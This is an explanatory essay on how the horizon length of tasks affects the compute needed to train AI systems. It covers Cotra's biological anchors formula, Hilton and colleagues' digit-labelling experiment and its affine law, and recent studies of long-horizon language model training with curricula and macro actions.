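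The best-known attempt to put a number on the cost of length assumes proportional growth. Ajeya Cotra was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, when she set out to forecast the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the human brain as a guide to how large such a model would have to be. She then estimated the compute needed to train it with the formula

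training compute = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of arithmetic operations the model performs per subjective second. *Grokking Bioanchors*, by the research group Epoch AI, defines a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a human can in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point. The last term, K·P^α, is the number of data points needed to train a model with P parameters. Cotra put α at about 0.8, so a model with twice as many parameters needs about 1.7 times as many data points.

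A data point here can be more than one word or one image. Epoch AI describes the effective horizon length as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra told the podcast host Filan (2021) that a data point could be one word that a language model tries to predict, a ten-minute game of StarCraft with a result at the end, or an hour spent on a maths problem before looking up the answer. At the extreme, it could be an animal's whole life, after which it has either reproduced or not.

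Cotra also told Filan that delay worried her more than noise. If a coin flip determined whether an image classifier received feedback on a correct answer, the classifier would need more images but could process them in parallel. An agent that must do five things in sequence before it gets any feedback has to wait, however clear the feedback is. She was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but not that they would be as short. The discount rates in Atari experiments around 2015 implied a time horizon of seven seconds, while those for Dota and StarCraft in 2020 implied five to ten minutes.

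One of her examples shows how strongly H affects the result. She estimated the cost of training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does, assuming each data point would take an hour of play. The model would have about 3 billion parameters and perform 10^11 operations per subjective second. With K = 1,700, it would need about 65 billion data points, or more than seven million years of play. The total is about 2×10^25 operations, which Cotra priced at $200 million. (Her printed calculation uses 10^11 for P, but its total matches P = 3 billion.) If each data point took only one second of play, the same formula would give a cost of about $65,000.

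For a transformative model, her central estimates were 10^16 operations per subjective second and 3×10^14 parameters. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought that any value from one second to several years was plausible. She divided this range into three cases:

| Case | Range of H | Median H | Median training compute (operations) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
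| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | about 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |

The remaining 35% went to other ways of estimating the compute and to the possibility that all of them were too low. The median H is about a million times larger in the long case than in the short one, so the formula should raise the compute by six orders of magnitude. Cotra's rounded compute medians differ by seven orders of magnitude, while the slightly different medians that Epoch AI gives differ by five.

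Cotra took a horizon of a year seriously because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, had needed 400,000 subjective years of play. Natural selection presumably developed efficient learning over many generations, each lasting months or years, and it might take equally long to tell which of two similar models is the better learner. She called this a "naive" default, and gave the medium case the highest probability because developers might find shortcuts. For example, human overseers can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, just as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. In some tasks, the agent also acts only at the beginning, and simulating the consequences should take much less compute than running the agent.

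Cotra assumed that the need for data grows in proportion to the effective horizon. When a reader of the draft asked why, she agreed that the form of the relation was very uncertain. She did predict a linear relation in clean artificial cases. For example, she expected that inserting a blank screen after every normal frame of an Atari game would double the training compute. But this is an unusually simple way to lengthen a task, because the blank frames add no decisions that matter.

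### How much of the training has to be long?

The formula multiplies every data point by H, but a model may learn most of what it needs from short ones. A language model pretrained on text gets feedback after every word, and can learn facts, language and a good deal about how people plan and carry out projects. If a developer then needs only a few long tasks to finish the training, the average horizon stays short even though the model ends up doing long tasks. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the cost of training, which is partly why she gave the short case 20%.

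Cotra illustrated the idea with an agent that has to control a complicated body and gets a reward only after moving left for 10,000 timesteps. Learning to move is difficult, but the feedback comes quickly. The reward for continuing left comes much later, but that behavior is so simple that a few examples might be enough to learn it. OpenAI's Dota system may have been similar. She thought it beat people largely through fast combat skills, while its strategy over a whole game was mediocre.

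This saves much compute only if the long data points are extremely rare, though. If 1% of the data points last a year, the average is still more than three and a half days, so the saving is only two orders of magnitude. Cotra also considered a mixture of timescales rising in tenfold steps from one second to 32 years, where a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same fraction of the remainder to the next, and so on. With q = 0.2 the average horizon is 4.4 years, and with q = 0.8 it is 15 minutes. Even then, the 32-year data points make up more than half of the average, although only about one data point in two million is that long.

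Another reader of the draft tried to calculate the saving from pretraining. The calculation used a published scaling law for transfer, the benefit that training on one kind of data brings to another:

D_T = 19,000 · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

Here D_F is the amount of data from the new task, N is the number of parameters, and D_T is the amount of new-task data that the pretraining is worth. The reader assumed that the transformative task had a horizon 10^7 times longer than the pretraining task, and that the model needed the equivalent of 10^13 long data points. If M is the compute needed to learn a short-horizon version from scratch, learning the long one from scratch costs 10^7·M. Under the transfer law, a larger model gets more out of its pretraining and needs fewer long examples. The reader calculated the total for a model c times larger as

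M · (c^1.8 + 7.74×10^11 · c^(−2.1))

The first term is the pretraining and the second is the training on long tasks. The total is lowest, at 6×10^5·M, when c is about 1,160. Pretraining would then cut the cost by a factor of about 16, much less than the factor of 10^7 between the two horizons.

However, the second term leaves out that a model c times larger also needs about c times as much compute for each long example, which changes the exponent from −2.1 to −1.1. The lowest possible total is then about 5×10^7·M, which is more compute than training from scratch would take, so the saving disappears. The reader had called the calculation "super bogus" because its constants came from models that learned from text before learning to complete code, and might be completely different for long tasks. The calculation is poor evidence for or against the objection, but it does show that the size of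 the saving depends on constants that would have to be measured on long tasks.

Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* similarly argues that applying the hypothesis directly would overestimate training compute. The hypothesis is that the compute needed to learn a task depends on the model's size and the task's horizon length, with an exponent common to all tasks. Balancing a pole gives feedback in under a second, while running a company may not give it for years, a difference of up to eight orders of magnitude. If the hypothesis held regardless of the training method, the difference in compute would be just as large. But Epoch argues that transfer and curricula can avoid much of this extra compute.

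The rule could still hold for a model trained directly on the task. Epoch found weak theoretical support for it, including a result that reinforcement learning needs proportionally more samples for longer horizons. The empirical evidence was inconclusive, because the measured relation between model size and data varied widely between studies, and even expert teams had probably got some of the exponents wrong. Even with the right exponent, someone would still have to determine the horizon length. A person learning to run a company probably gets much of the useful feedback in far less than a year, but nobody knows how to divide the job into shorter tasks and weigh their importance.

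A more promising suggestion from Epoch, which it had not yet tested, is to divide training into phases, each with its own horizon length, and estimate the compute for each separately. If pretraining uses a fixed amount of compute and the number of long examples stays the same, the total would follow an affine law, a + b·h, where h is the horizon length of the long phase. Suppose that training on one-hour tasks uses 1% of the total compute. Switching to tasks that take a 40-hour working week would raise the total by only 39%, and tasks that take a working month would multiply it by about 2.7. Longer tasks would add little to the total at first, and would add a lot only once the long phase used as much compute as pretraining.

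### Are longer tasks always harder?

All of this assumes that a longer version of a task is harder to learn. In an online discussion of scaling laws that researchers had yet to measure, one commenter pointed out that episode length was missing. Studies of reinforcement learning usually measured how performance on a game of a given length improved with more episodes, which doesn't show how hard a longer version would be to learn. In games such as Go, length also depends on the opponent. A stronger opponent may make the games longer and increase the training needed, but the extra training need not be due to the length.

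The commenter first gave the case that longer tasks are strictly harder. A longer episode has more possible states and sequences of actions for the same reward, and theoretical limits on how well an agent can learn often get worse with episode length, sometimes with its square. If longer tasks were strictly harder, that would be useful for safety, because tests on short tasks would give an upper bound on ability at longer ones. Excellent short-term performance would then appear as a warning before an AI system could carry out plans with major consequences.

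But many of those theoretical limits concern regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the ideal strategy. Regret can only grow as an episode gets longer, so it is a poor measure of how much reward a good strategy can earn. More time also gives an agent more room to correct mistakes. A manager who makes a bad hire can replace that person, so a company can succeed without every hiring decision being right. In Go, a strong player with unlimited moves can build an advantage slowly, but a limit of 70 moves might force risky invasions.

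Exploration may also account for some of the apparent difficulty, because an agent can struggle to discover a solution that it could easily learn from an example. Suppose an agent has to move n steps along a line before it gets any reward. An agent that moves at random may need an enormous number of attempts, as with p^(−h) above, but one with a recording of an expert may solve the problem almost at once.

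Some of the commenter's other examples are less convincing. One compares a chess program that can foresee checkmate an hour ahead with a robot that may struggle to move a pawn without knocking over other pieces. These are different tasks, not long and short versions of the same one. In another, a grandmaster plays better with more time on the clock, but he is thinking longer about each move, not playing a game with more moves.

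The Dota example is more relevant because it compares the training horizon with the resulting behaviour. The system learned to have its whole team fight the game's most powerful monster for an item that might only become useful 20 or 30 minutes later, far beyond the agents' training horizon. The commenter doubted that a task's length even correlated meaningfully with how badly AI systems would do on it. That seems too strong for versions of one task that differ only in length, because longer attempts make training take longer unless the agent learns from fewer of them. But it is a fair warning against predicting how much training a month-long project would require from its length alone.

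### What happened to Cotra's forecast

Cotra's original forecast centred on the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes as no longer plausible. The post attributes the error mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Cotra relied largely on one study of image recognition and assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but later data suggested about 200%. Computing power also grew faster than expected, so effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. When John Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the predicted date for artificial general intelligence moved to 2030.

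Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of horizon case matters very little because the high and low estimates cancel out. Keeping only the medium case, with horizons of hours to days, barely changes the forecast. But the cases can be far apart even when dropping some of them barely moves the average. Closing a gap of six orders of magnitude takes almost eleven years at the growth rate Cotra expected and almost six at the later rate. Even the shorter time is a large difference in a forecast about the next decade.

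Cotra had already moved her own forecast to 2040 by 2022, and Astral Codex Ten supposes it is now earlier still. The retrospective finds that her critics were partly right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, was right that her dates were too late, but the new paradigm he expected to overtake the calculation has not appeared so far. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that the forecast rested mostly on Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power, which mattered less than expected. But he had also warned in passing that her estimate of algorithmic progress was thinly researched, and that estimate was the main error.

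None of these results tests the effective horizon length. Astral Codex Ten says that METR's measurements rule out the seconds-long case, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are well into tasks that take hours. But METR measures the length of task that a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's H is the amount of experience in each training data point. A model could learn almost everything from data points lasting seconds and still complete a task that takes a person a day, which would be evidence for the seconds-long case.

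## What happened when only the horizon length was varied?

Sixteen months before Schulman's conversation with Patel, Hilton, Schulman and colleagues published an experiment that lengthened the horizon of a single task from 1 timestep to 256. They trained small neural networks from scratch to label handwritten digits, and varied how many later rewards the training credited to each answer. The experience the networks needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. Schulman had therefore already helped to find one fairly clean law for length when he told Patel that he was not sure he expected one. His doubt is consistent with that result because the digit task leaves out most of what makes a month-long project hard.

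### A score measured in compute

The digit task was part of a wider study of scaling in reinforcement learning, which also covered one-on-one Dota 2 and three simpler video games, CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot. To compare models of different sizes, Hilton and colleagues first needed a measure of performance that improved smoothly. The usual measure, average reward per episode, rises unevenly in games like StarPilot, where the later points take little additional skill.

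Their solution was intrinsic performance, the least training compute needed to reach an agent's average score with a model of any size in the same family. Suppose reaching 15 points takes at least 10^16 operations. Every agent that scores 15 then has an intrinsic performance of 10^16, even if it took 10^17 operations because its model was too large or too small.

They found that intrinsic performance approximately follows the formula

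I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of environment interactions in training. The exponent α_N sets how fast performance improves with model size when interactions are unlimited, and α_E sets how fast it improves with interactions when model size is unlimited. The constants N_c and E_c scale the two terms. The first term is large when the model is too small, and the second is large when training is too short. The exponent β is given by 1/β = 1/α_N + 1/α_E.

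Part of this is true by definition. The most efficient agent at each level of compute has an intrinsic performance equal to that compute, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line in any game. The line is therefore not evidence that skill grows as a power of compute. The empirical finding is that a single conversion from scores to compute makes the learning curves of all the model sizes fit one formula. The conversion was flexible, because Hilton and colleagues estimated it together with the constants and allowed any function that rises with the score. But the fit could still have failed, because the same conversion had to work for every model size.

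In two of the games, intrinsic performance could also be checked against a natural measure of skill, and it mostly agreed. In CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin or fails to, the ratio of failures to successes fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3 for every tenfold increase in intrinsic performance. In Dota 2, a standard rating of players' strength also followed the formula, except at the highest ratings. Without a natural measure of skill, the formula cannot predict a score that no trained model has reached, which is why Zheng and colleagues later used Elo ratings.

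The formula also gives the best model size for a given budget. If training compute C is proportional to N times E, the best size grows as

N ∝ C^(1/(1 + α_N/α_E))

With an exponent of 0.8, for example, ten times the compute should go to a model 6.3 times as large, trained on 1.6 times as many interactions. The statement in the paper's abstract that horizon length "mostly changes the coefficient but not the exponent" is about this relation between compute and the best model size. This exponent is easy to confuse with the one Patel asked about, which relates compute to task length.

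### Digits and irrelevant rewards

At each timestep of the digit task, the agent sees an image drawn at random from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and chooses a label. It immediately receives a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Its answer does not affect which digit comes next, and there are no episodes, so Hilton and colleagues measured the share of correct labels.

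Each reward depends only on the latest answer, but the training algorithm is designed without that assumption because actions have delayed effects in most tasks. It estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better the action turned out than the agent's average behaviour in that situation. The estimator has two settings, γ and λ, and comes from an earlier paper led by Schulman, *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015).

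The discount factor γ sets how far ahead rewards count toward an action's credit. The other setting, λ, controls how much the algorithm relies on the rewards that actually followed versus a value function, which is a learned prediction of future reward. With λ = 1, the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards that followed and subtracts the value function's prediction. This estimate has no bias beyond that from discounting, but it is noisy because it includes the randomness of every later step. Lowering λ reduces the noise but adds bias if the value function is inaccurate.

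Hilton and colleagues set λ to 1 and varied γ according to

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

At h = 1, γ is 0 and the algorithm credits each answer with only its own reward. At h = 256, γ is about 0.992, and the algorithm also credits each answer with a long series of later rewards that it did not cause. The experiment covered ten horizons (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 192 and 256) and ten model sizes, from about 62,000 parameters to 32 million. Each run lasted about 34 million interactions. The results are averages over the middle 16 of 20 random seeds.

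The minimum batch size also changed with the horizon. Training became unstable if it began with batches that were too small, and the best minimum depended on the horizon. The researchers set it to 16√h, so it rose from 16 interactions at h = 1 to 256 at h = 256. Given their results, they later thought a constant plus a term proportional to h would have made more sense.

The digit task has no delayed effects for the agent to learn about, so a longer horizon can only do harm, and the experiment measures only that harm. In Dota 2, a longer horizon improved the agent, although Berner and colleagues found that the gains diminished at the longest horizons. They tested this only on an already skilled agent, because they did not expect long-range planning from one that had just begun to learn. In a game like Dota 2, too short a horizon leaves out consequences that matter. Schulman and colleagues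 consider this kind of bias more dangerous than noise, because training may settle on a poor strategy however much data it has.

### Why the cost should be affine

Hilton and colleagues predicted the form of the law from the noise in training. At every update, the algorithm estimates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's parameters. The later rewards add random noise to this estimate. The next reward has weight γ, the one after it γ², and so on. Since the digits are independent, the variances add, and the total is

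γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + … = γ²/(1 − γ²)

times the variance of one reward. Substituting the formula for γ gives (h + 1/h − 2)/4.

| Horizon length h | Discount factor γ | Noise from later rewards (variance of one reward = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 15.5 |
| 256 | 0.99 | 63.5 |

The noise is zero at h = 1, and beyond the first few horizons it roughly doubles whenever h doubles. The variance of the whole gradient (strictly a covariance matrix, since a network has many parameters) is then approximately

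Σ + Π(h + 1/h − 2)

Σ is the noise in the task itself. An agent learning from a few digits gets a noisy gradient even if the algorithm credits every answer correctly. Π is the noise from imperfect credit assignment. Neither depends on h, so the variance is affine in h apart from the small 1/h term.

It takes one more step to get from variance to cost. If the variance becomes three times as large, averaging over three times as many interactions brings it back to where it was. The number of interactions needed for a given improvement is therefore also affine in h. Σ and Π both change as the agent learns, but adding up affine amounts over the course of training gives another affine amount, so reaching a given accuracy should take

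E = a + b·h

interactions. The constants a and b depend on the size of the model and on the target accuracy.

The proof is only a sketch, and it describes a simpler training algorithm than the one used in the experiments. It also depends on λ = 1, while the StarPilot experiments used the more usual 0.95. If the value function predicts the average reward for every digit, the same algebra with λ = 0.95 gives noise of about 8 at h = 256, instead of 63.5, and the noise never rises above about 9.3 however long the horizon becomes. The amount of training needed would then level off. So the proportional term is partly a result of how the algorithm assigns credit, and a good value function could remove much of it. Such a function is easy to learn when every digit is independent, but for a long project it would have to predict from half-finished work how well the project would turn out.

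### The fit

To test the prediction, Hilton and colleagues counted the interactions each model size needed to label 99% of digits correctly at each horizon. The counts closely followed straight lines. Their graph covers roughly 1 to 6 million interactions, so making the horizon 256 times longer increased the number needed by well under a factor of ten.

The fit was worse for short horizons and for the larger models. At the shortest horizons, the number of interactions even fell as the horizon grew, which contradicts the theory. The researchers suspected the training settings. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, may have followed a poor schedule, or the way they rescaled rewards may have weakened two penalties in the algorithm as the horizon grew.

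The affine law describes these results well across most of the range, but nobody has shown that it predicts results beyond that range. Its form came from theory before they looked at the counts, so the fit is better evidence than it would be if they had chosen the curve afterwards because it fit. But they fitted a and b separately for each model size, and did not report testing whether a fit to the shorter horizons predicted the longest ones, which would have been easy with ten horizons up to 256.

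The law also gives the compute needed at a fixed model size, whereas Patel's question is about the least compute that suffices. A developer could choose the model size that needs the least compute at each horizon. For each size, compute plotted against horizon length is a straight line, so the minimum across sizes could become less steep as the horizon grows, but not steeper. If the law's constants are positive, the least compute would therefore never grow faster than in proportion to the horizon.

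They also didn't count the compute used to run the environment, which is negligible for images of digits. A real environment might take as much compute to run as the model. If that compute is the same for every interaction, counting it multiplies a and b by the same factor, and the law stays affine.

### The coefficient, the exponent and Dota 2

The theory also predicts that once the horizon length h is large enough for the proportional term to dominate, doubling h should double the compute at which any given model size is best. On a logarithmic graph of best model size against compute, the line should move to the right without changing its slope. Hilton and colleagues report that the line mainly moved to the right, but also became shallower.

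The equations they fitted show how much. The last two columns in the table below give the compute at which a model of the stated size is the best choice, calculated from these equations and scaled so that the value at h = 1 is 1.

| Horizon length h | Exponent for best model size | Largest model on the efficient frontier (parameters) | Compute, 62,000 parameters | Compute, 987,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
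| 1 | 0.80 | 15.8 million | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 3.9 million | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.77 | 7.7 million | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 0.71 | 3.9 million | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 128 | 0.71 | 3.9 million | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 0.66 | 1.0 million | 2.2 | 4.8 |

The longest horizon multiplies the compute by 2.2 for the small model and by 4.8 for the larger one. If the horizon changed only the coefficient, the last two columns would be the same.

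The paper attributes the falling exponent to a measurement problem. An exponent is reliable only if the models have trained for long enough to reach the efficient frontier, the best performance possible for the compute spent. At long horizons the larger models never reached it, so the fit extrapolated. The third column supports this explanation, since at h = 256 the largest model on the frontier had only a sixteenth as many parameters as at h = 1. According to the paper, the exponents for long horizons are therefore probably too low. That is plausible, but it makes the constant exponent at long horizons a prediction of the theory that the measurements do not yet confirm.

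The measured exponents may also all be too high. The most careful measurement for language models gave about 0.5, and Hilton and colleagues mention a conjecture that good enough measurements would give about 0.5 in every domain, though they considered their own results inconclusive. In StarPilot they found exponents of 0.65 on the easy setting and 0.54 on the hard one. Zheng and colleagues, who trained separate models for each compute budget, got 0.44 in the same game and 0.43 in Craftax. They used a different algorithm and measured model size in operations per frame, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the method of measurement can change the exponent as much as the horizon appeared to. Zheng and colleagues kept the discount factor at 0.999, so they did not test the effect of the horizon.

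Later summaries tend to drop these qualifications. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training agents that act over many turns, cites the experiment as showing that horizon length changes the coefficient "but not the exponent", leaving out the word "mostly". It uses the finding to support the idea that agents should be allowed more turns as they become more competent. The digit experiment gives little support for that idea, because its agents had no turns to limit and gained nothing from a longer horizon.

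Differences between tasks were much larger than any effect of horizon length within the digit task. The exponents for Dota 2 and for digits with a horizon of 1 are similar, at 0.76 and 0.80, but a model of the same size has to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2 to be compute-efficient. Hilton and colleagues think that horizon length, defined more broadly, could explain much of this gap. They suggest using the delay between the actions the agent is currently learning and the resulting rewards. That delay could grow during training, as the agent masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to skills whose rewards come later.

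This hypothesis is reasonable, but the factor of 2,000 isn't a test of it, because Dota 2 differs from digit labelling in almost every respect, including what the agent observes, how many actions it can take and whether it has an opponent. The coefficient can also vary a lot without any delayed reward. In an earlier comparison cited in the paper, models needed about 20 times as much training to predict small images as to predict text.

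### Why a power law would mislead

An affine law can look like a power law over a limited range, with an exponent that depends on the range. The table shows an invented example with a = 1 million interactions and b = 15,000. The local slope is the exponent of the power law that best matches the curve at that point, and equals b·h/(a + b·h).

| Horizon length h | Interactions needed | Local slope |
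|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 million | 0.01 |
| 8 | 1.12 million | 0.11 |
| 64 | 1.96 million | 0.49 |
| 256 | 4.84 million | 0.79 |
| 4,096 | 62.4 million | 0.98 |

Going from h = 1 to h = 256 multiplies the number of interactions needed by 4.8. A power law fitted only to the horizons 1 and 8 would have an exponent of about 0.05 and predict 1.3 million interactions at h = 256, little more than a quarter of the true number. A power law fitted only to 64 and 256 would have an exponent of 0.65 and predict about 30 million interactions at h = 4,096, less than half the true number. The two exponents differ by a factor of more than ten, although both fits use accurate data from the same simple law.

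The slope reaches one half when h equals a/b, which is about 67 in this example. To predict the resources a longer task needs, one therefore has to know how its horizon length compares with a/b. A power law fitted to short tasks does not show this, and it always underestimates the resources that long tasks need.

### What the experiment left out

Hilton and colleagues do not think anyone should rely on the precise values of their constants. One problem is that they took results for different compute budgets from different points in the same training run. The best learning rate depends on how long a run will last, so each budget should have its own run with its own schedule. They did not have enough compute for this, and instead used one schedule that seemed to work across many budgets. They had tuned it on StarPilot and thought in hindsight that they should have retuned it for the digits.

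The constants also changed during training. When they fitted the formula separately to early, middle and late periods of the digit runs, α_E was clearly lower in the first two, especially at short horizons. Their exponents come from the late period, which began after about 4.2 million interactions. Many of the models must have reached 99% accuracy before then, so the affine result and the exponents describe partly different stages of learning.

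The simplicity of the task matters more. Even an agent that guesses at random labels one digit in ten correctly and learns from its reward immediately, so it never faces an exponentially long wait for a first success. Lengthening the horizon does not make rewards rarer either, since 256 timesteps still bring 256 rewards. The experiment therefore does not measure how much more training a longer horizon requires for reasons other than credit assignment.

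The algebra also relies on the timesteps being independent. The variances simply add because no digit depends on an earlier one. In a real project, an early mistake can affect everything that follows, so later outcomes are correlated. If every pair of later rewards had the same positive correlation, the variance of their sum would eventually grow with the square of their number. But later rewards in a real project also contain information about the action, as well as noise. Which effect is larger would depend on the task, and the proof does not cover it.

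### What it means for compute forecasts

Cotra had expected the data requirement to grow linearly with the horizon in clean artificial cases. The digit task is such a case, but it matches her expectation only for long horizons. Hilton and colleagues say their result validates and refines her analysis. They add that the data requirement becomes proportional to the horizon only once the fixed part of it is negligible, and that it is unclear whether this ever happens in realistic tasks.

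After the paper came out, a reader asked Hilton whether its results should raise or lower estimates of the compute needed for long-horizon training. He replied that it depended on what one had expected. Someone who had assumed that data requirements were proportional to the horizon should lower their estimate, because part of the requirement does not depend on the horizon. But the experiment ignored sparse rewards, and a forecast that also accounted for them might be higher overall.

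With the invented constants above, the first correction matters much more at short horizons. Going from h = 1 to h = 256 would multiply the resources needed by 4.8, whereas strict proportionality would multiply them by 256. Going from 256 to 2,560 would multiply them by 8.1 rather than 10. A forecast that assumes proportionality would therefore overestimate the resources needed for long tasks many times over if it extrapolated from very short tasks, but would be nearly right if it started from tasks well beyond a/b.

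Hilton also thought the paper gave some support to the part of Cotra's framework that treats a transformative model as a large neural network. Compute still followed a power law in model size under reinforcement learning, with an exponent similar to that for predicting text or images, and the multiplier varied greatly between environments. Someone might therefore put more weight on that part, which could move their overall forecast in either direction.

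For a forecast that extrapolates so far, though, the uncertainty about the model-size exponent may matter more than the affine correction. Cotra's central estimate was a model with 3×10^14 parameters, about ten million times as many as the largest network in the digit experiment. Making a model that much larger takes about 6×10^8 times as much compute if the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.8, but 10^14 times as much if the exponent is 0.5, a difference of more than five orders of magnitude.

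## Does length do the same in larger agents and language models?

The digit experiment lengthened the span over which training assigned credit, but each answer was still independent of the others. In 2025 and 2026 several groups lengthened the task itself, mostly for language models that could already do the short version. Training directly on the long version often failed completely, and a different training method often fixed this. In these experiments, how much harder length makes training therefore depends heavily on the method.

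### More moves under the same rules

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, built tasks that require the same decision rules and kind of reasoning and differ only in how many actions they take to finish. In Sudoku, for example, they could vary the number of empty cells. They also used a web-shopping test and Rush Hour, a sliding puzzle in which the player clears a path for one car. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a short summary of the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and there was also a check on a model with 4 billion.

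Longer tasks made reinforcement learning severely unstable. Another secondhand summary, WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), reports that performance collapsed in training on puzzles with about 20 to 30 empty cells but held up in training on shorter ones. Kim and colleagues blame exploration and credit assignment. A rough calculation shows how credit assignment could make a model worse, rather than just slow its improvement. Suppose a model fills each cell correctly 95% of the time and the puzzle has 30 empty cells. It then fails 79% of its attempts, and an outcome reward penalises all 30 moves in a failed attempt even though, on average, about 28 of them are correct.

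Kim and colleagues then tried horizon reduction, changing the task so that fewer decisions separate an action from its reward. They let the agent use macro actions, which combine several moves, such as filling three cells at once. They also tried subgoals, such as completing one 3×3 block, which can earn their own reward during training. According to the lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, these changes made training more stable and improved performance on all three kinds of task. WisPaper adds that macro actions worked better when the model chose their length. According to labindex, training eventually collapsed when the researchers artificially lengthened the horizon again. This is good evidence that the number of decisions caused the training problems.

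The reason macro actions help is less obvious. If every cell has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance of filling 30 cells correctly is 21% however the model groups them. Grouping cells raises that chance only if some errors arise once per round, for instance when the model misreads the board or starts a new line of reasoning. If each of ten rounds had a 95% chance of being right, the model would succeed 60% of the time. Fewer rounds also leave a shorter record to read and fewer decisions that could have caused a failure. Subgoals help by adding feedback, which requires someone to be able to check a half-finished result. That is easy for a block of Sudoku and much harder for a research project.

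### From short tasks to long ones

Models trained with a reduced horizon also did better on versions of the task longer than those they had trained on, which Kim and colleagues call horizon generalization. In WisPaper's example, a model trained on Sudoku puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could solve puzzles with 45. Some transfer follows from step accuracy alone. A model that solves 80% of puzzles with 25 empty cells and keeps the same accuracy per cell should solve 67% of those with 45. A long Sudoku also becomes a short one as the model fills it in, so the last 25 moves are like those in training. According to WisPaper, the transfer did not extend to puzzles that need a new solving technique, and a month-long project is likely to need several new techniques.

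Step accuracy can fall when a task gets longer. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), researchers trained the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to imitate correct actions in four-step workflows. It then completed every four-step workflow, but only 25% of those with eight steps and none with sixteen. The researchers also measured its accuracy at each step when given a correct history up to that point. Past the fourth step, accuracy fell to 68.8% in the eight-step workflows and 50.4% in the sixteen-step ones. At those rates, the model would get the last four steps of an eight-step workflow right 22% of the time, close to the observed 25%, and the last twelve of a sixteen-step workflow right about 0.03% of the time. The step-horizon formula therefore describes these failures quite well, but only with the accuracy measured on the longer task, since the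 perfect accuracy at four steps would have predicted no failures.

A small amount of training on long tasks may fix this. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) uses a controlled environment to track planning ability from pretraining to later stages. Models that had learned only the individual skills struggled to combine them, but adding a little long-horizon data to pretraining improved their planning. This supports a suggestion Cotra had considered, that a few long examples might be enough to finish a training run made up mostly of short ones. However, imperfect long sequences severely damaged planning. Models also generalised better if they wrote out how each action would change the situation than if they predicted the next action directly.

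### A curriculum of chained problems

A developer with few long tasks can make them from short ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) did this in *h1* with GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, by making each answer an input to the next problem. In one example, a babysitter's pay for 50 minutes sets the price of a wallet, and the amount still needed to buy it becomes the number of pages in a letter. The model receives the whole chain at once and earns a reward only if the last answer is right.

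They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on chains of one problem, then two, and so on up to five. Each stage used 200 chains and lasted 200 training steps. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | After training on shorter chains only | After the curriculum reached this length or beyond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 58.5% |
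| 3 | 20.1% | – | 37.8% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% |

Most of the gain on four- and five-problem chains came before the model had trained on any chain that long. Accuracy on the longest chains nearly tripled, but the final model still failed nine out of ten of them.

Motwani and colleagues compared the curriculum with other ways of using similar problems. Training on single problems barely helped with chains, and training only on five-problem chains did not help with long ones. Mixing the curriculum's five lengths at random also brought no improvement, even with the same amount of compute. This last comparison is the most informative because only the order of training differed.

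They also argue that long chains take more than accuracy on single problems. The untrained model solved 82.8% of those, so with independent errors it should have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, almost twice the 35.1% it managed. They suggest that the model also needs skills such as keeping track of intermediate values, and write the probability that its work is still correct after problem j as

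s_j = p · σ_j · s_(j−1)

p is the accuracy on single problems and σ_j is the extra reliability needed at position j, with s_0 = 1. The chaining itself may account for part of the gap, since it puts unfamiliar numbers into the later problems, which may make them harder.

The formula does not give a simple law for length, because σ_j can take any value at each position. For the untrained model, dividing the accuracy at each length by the accuracy at one problem fewer gives 42%, 57%, 33% and 53%. These ratios show no clear trend, though each length has its own test chains. After the curriculum, the ratio from four problems to five was 52%, almost the same as the untrained model's 53%. The large gain at five problems therefore seems to come from getting through the first four more often, not from handling the fifth better.

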